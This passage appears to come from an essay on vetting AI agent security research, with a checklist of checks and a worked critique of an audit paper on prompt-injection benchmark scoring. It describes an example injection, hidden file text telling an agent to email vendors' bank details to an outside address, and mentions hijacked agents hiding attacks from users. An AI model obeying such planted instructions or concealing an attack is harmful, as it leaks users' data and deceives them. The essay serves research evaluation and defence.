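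Automated forecasts are also inconsistent. In the last round of a competition run by the Center for Open Science, only 8 of 15 teams beat a baseline that ignored the papers. Language models seem more useful for rerunning analyses than for predicting outcomes. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using them to screen papers rather than to replace expert judgment.

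### A vetting procedure

If impressions are weak evidence, a reader's time is better spent on checks that can fail. The ones below run from cheap to expensive.

| Time | Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Threat model: what the attacker knows, controls and may retry | A static result presented as robustness; unequal attempts |
| Minutes | Model version, access route and dates | A rate that belongs to another model |
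| Minutes | Judge: what it counts, and who checked it | Missing refusals or tool names counted as harm |
| Minutes | The references behind the main claims | Invented sources, and real ones that don't support the claim |
| Minutes | Arithmetic: counts, totals and agreement between tables | Copying errors, missing runs, samples too small for the claim |
| An hour | Code that places the injection and scores the run | Undelivered injections, faulty rules, a defense left on in the baseline |
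| An hour | Traces, matched against a few table entries | Reported results that no run produced |
| An hour | Ten cases read by hand | Judge errors, impossible tasks, unreadable output scored as safe |
| A day | Rerun of a random subset | Missing settings, lucky runs, a model that has changed |
| A day | Second judge on the same saved outputs | A ranking that depends on the judge |
| A day | Adaptive attacker | A defense that stops only the attacks it was built for |

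Before judging a paper, it helps to write down its main claim in words its authors would accept. *The hard part isn't noticing when papers are bad*, a forum post that gives this advice, points out that every paper has questionable choices if a reader looks hard enough, so what matters is whether a flaw is fatal to the main claim. *How Should We Critique Research?* similarly proposes checking whether a criticism would change a conclusion or a decision. An injection that never reached the agent would, but a misprinted percentage in an appendix usually wouldn't.

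The forum post also includes advice to critics not to dwell on missing citations. A commenter objects that researchers can be unaware of a whole body of work that casts doubt on their method. The objection holds for at least one omission in agent security, because if a 2026 defense paper doesn't mention adaptive attacks, the defense probably wasn't tested against them.

For the threat model, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends reporting results for attackers who ignore the defense, results for attackers who adapt to it, and the rate at which the defense blocks harmless actions. A reader can look for these three numbers in a minute. If the results for adaptive attackers are missing, the paper hasn't tested robustness, even if its code is correct.

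Reading ten cases catches common errors well. If a fault affects 20% of the cases, ten random cases have an 89% chance of including at least one example. For a fault that affects 5%, the chance is only 40%, and ten clean cases are still consistent with a fault rate of up to 28%. For an attack paper, most of the ten should be reported successes, since any false successes will be among them. For a defense paper, most should be reported attack failures, and the reader should check that the injected text appears in what the agent read.

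A one-day rerun can use a small sample. Fifty random cases give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points around a rate of 50%, which is enough to expose a large error but not to settle a close comparison. If an adaptive attack fails to break the defense, the rerun also needs a control, such as an older defense that the same attack can break.

It is better to stop checking when no remaining check could change what the reader will do than to add the checks up into a score. The Center for Open Science reports that different measures of credibility were only weakly related across its program, so passing one check is a poor reason to skip another.

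### The procedure applied to one audit

Shaw's *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, from September 2026, is a good test case because it criticizes how other researchers measure. It also puts readers on guard because it has one author, AI assistants helped write the code and draft the text, it doesn't name the benchmark it audits, and the full attack suites are unpublished.

**Minutes.** The threat model is clear. The attacker can plant text in emails, files and database entries but can't see the user's request or the defense. The attacks are static, as Shaw acknowledges. The paper names its models but doesn't give the numerical precision of the three that ran locally, and precision can matter a lot for small models. The judge is code that checks the arguments of each tool call, which is a sound choice.

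The references are a bigger problem because none of them identifies the audited benchmark or the source of the 62.8% success rate that the paper disputes. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the four defects existed. The main works it cites on injection benchmarks and adaptive attacks are real, and it describes them fairly.

Most of the arithmetic is consistent. The headline rates, 21.7% and 1.2%, match 56 and 3 successes in 258 runs, the number expected from six conditions with 43 attacks each. The old 62.8% matches 27 of 43. The "eighteen-fold" inflation is closer to nineteen-fold when calculated from the counts, but the difference is harmless.

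The paper gives the number of undelivered payloads as 39 in one section and 38 in another. Only 39 agrees with its figure of 91%, so the 38 looks like a slip. A more serious discrepancy is that the paper reports 282 runs, while four conditions with 52 ordinary tasks each and two with 12 each make 232. Anyone who wants to cite these discrepancies should first check them in the PDF, because converting a paper to text can alter digits.

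The 50 missing, unexplained runs affect one of the paper's corrections, which reduces the failures from 29 to 19 and the false-rejection rate to 6.7%. The failures in the paper's tables already add up to 19, so the ten that the correction removed must come from those 50 runs.

A likely source is the paper's separate test of whether models can use tools at all. Qwen2.5-coder failed all ten of its trivial tasks. Five passes through the test would make exactly 50 runs and add no attacks, though the paper attributes the 282 runs to only two models. If this guess is right, the correction shows the effect of including one model that can't use tools and doesn't measure the effect of the faulty environments that Shaw also blames.

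Shaw describes the harness and analysis scripts as open source, so a reader can inspect the scoring rules. But Shaw is withholding the attack suites and the results for individual scenarios until the final version appears. Until then, readers can't recompute the paper's tables, although Shaw calls them recomputable.

A reader therefore can't read ten cases, but the paper prints one. The user asks the agent to check vendors against a database, and a file contains hidden instructions to email the vendors' bank details to an outside address. Both the user's task and the injection involve a database query, the kind of overlap that caused errors under the old rule. The new rule requires an email to the attacker's address, so in this case the corrected scoring works as described.

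A reader can test the main idea without the withheld suites. In a day, they could write twenty scenarios of this type, run them on a current model, and score the same traces by tool name and then by arguments. Other benchmarks already independently support the idea. Agent Security Bench has a similar scoring flaw, and some injections in Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents never reached the model.

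| Claim in the audit | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by tool name can greatly inflate attack rates | High | Clear mechanism, fitting counts, a similar flaw elsewhere |
| It raised the rate from 1.2% to 21.7% on these runs | Fairly high | The same traces under two rules, but only one person has seen them |
| The audited benchmark had all four defects | Moderate | Specific description, unnamed benchmark |
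| Gemma 4 12B can use tools | High | Ten valid calls out of ten are enough to refute "cannot" |
| Llama's 62.8% was largely an artifact | Low to moderate | No source for the old figure, and no rescoring of the old traces |
| The false-rejection rate was 6.7% after correction | Very low | Fifty unexplained runs and an inconsistent definition |
| Hijacked agents may hide the attack from users | Very low as a general finding | One successful attack scenario |
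| Many of the field's alarming figures are artifacts | Low | One benchmark |

The definition of a false rejection is inconsistent. Shaw writes that an agent with no defense can't falsely reject anything, yet the tables list false-rejection rates of 7.7% and 8.3% for undefended agents, and the text attributes all of undefended Llama's rejections to a defense. This invalidates the paper's claims about false rejections but doesn't affect its claims about attack success, which use different runs and a different rule.

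The analysis of a language model as a security filter rests on equally little evidence. The paper reports that the filter's confidence separates malicious calls from legitimate ones with a score of 0.63, based on 367 decisions. Only one of those calls was malicious, so the score describes where that call ranked among the others. Shaw acknowledges that this part is underpowered.

The weights in the table don't depend on the number of authors or the use of AI. The paper discloses its AI assistance in detail. A second author might have caught the problems with the 38 and the 282, but the unnamed benchmark and the withheld traces reduce the paper's credibility much more, and would do so however many authors it had.

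### Matching the standard to the use

How sure a reader needs to be depends on what would follow from a mistake. If acting on a true claim brings a gain G, and acting on a false one brings a loss L, acting is worthwhile when:

probability > L / (L + G)

A company deciding whether to let an agent with a new defense handle payments needs to be at least 90% sure the defense works if a wrong decision would lose nine times what a right one would gain. If the company starts out 20% sure and the defense survives one independent adaptive test, it can be 56% sure. Surviving a second independent test of the same strength would raise that to 86%, and surviving a third would raise it to 97%. Before reaching 90%, the company can still use the defense as an extra layer if it also limits what the agent can do.

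A warning about an attack can be worth sending even when the preprint's claim is probably false. If a timely warning would prevent ten times as much harm as a false alarm would cause, about a 9% chance that the claim is true is enough. The sender should still state what they have checked, for instance that one documented run succeeded against a named product on a given date.

How much checking a citation needs depends partly on its wording. "Shaw found that a rule based on tool names reported 21.7% where a stricter rule found 1.2%, in one set of tests" needs only checks that take minutes. "Agent benchmarks overstate attack rates eighteen-fold" would need several audits of several benchmarks. If a writer's own argument would fail without the cited result, that result deserves at least an hour of checking.

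Researchers who build on a paper should rerun its baseline before adding anything, since an error there will carry over into their own results. *Paper-Reading for Gears* observes that most advice on reading papers is about how much confidence to place in a single claim. Researchers may also want to learn what to check in their own work. For example, someone designing a new harness can test for the defects listed in the audit, even if the audited benchmark never had them.

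### Newcomers and urgent warnings

Rules of thumb about whom to trust can shut out newcomers. An unknown researcher's paper may get no attention, so nobody checks it and the researcher never gains a reputation. This is a serious problem here because useful criticism often comes from outsiders. The procedure above avoids most of it by ignoring the author's name. Readers use a name partly as evidence of careful work, but reading the traces gives them much better evidence. A name is also a poor guide to whether a defense is robust, since Nasr and colleagues broke defenses from established research groups.

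Reputation still matters in two situations. The first is when authors withhold their attacks for good security reasons, so readers have to rely more on the authors' record. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, which they can reduce by releasing redacted traces or letting a known outsider inspect the full set. The second is when readers choose what to read. Nobody can spend even ten minutes on every preprint, and most people will start with names they know. Research groups could reserve some reading time for papers picked without regard to the author. The COVID-19 forecasts suggest that they could give this work to junior members, who did about as well as experienced ones.

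The objection about delay is strongest for attacks, because a new attack can harm people while readers wait for a rerun and a second judge before taking it seriously. Strict checking needn't delay a warning, though, because one well-recorded run is enough to show that an attack exists, and the vendor can try to repeat it the same afternoon. Checking how often the attack works and against whom takes longer, and those figures can follow later.

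Low standards for warnings also do harm that the simple formula leaves out. Each false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next warning, so L grows with the number of warnings someone sends. For defenses, the argument from urgency supports higher standards. Doubting a new defense for another month leaves an agent with fewer permissions during that time, while trusting it too early could expose every user's data to the first attacker who studies it.
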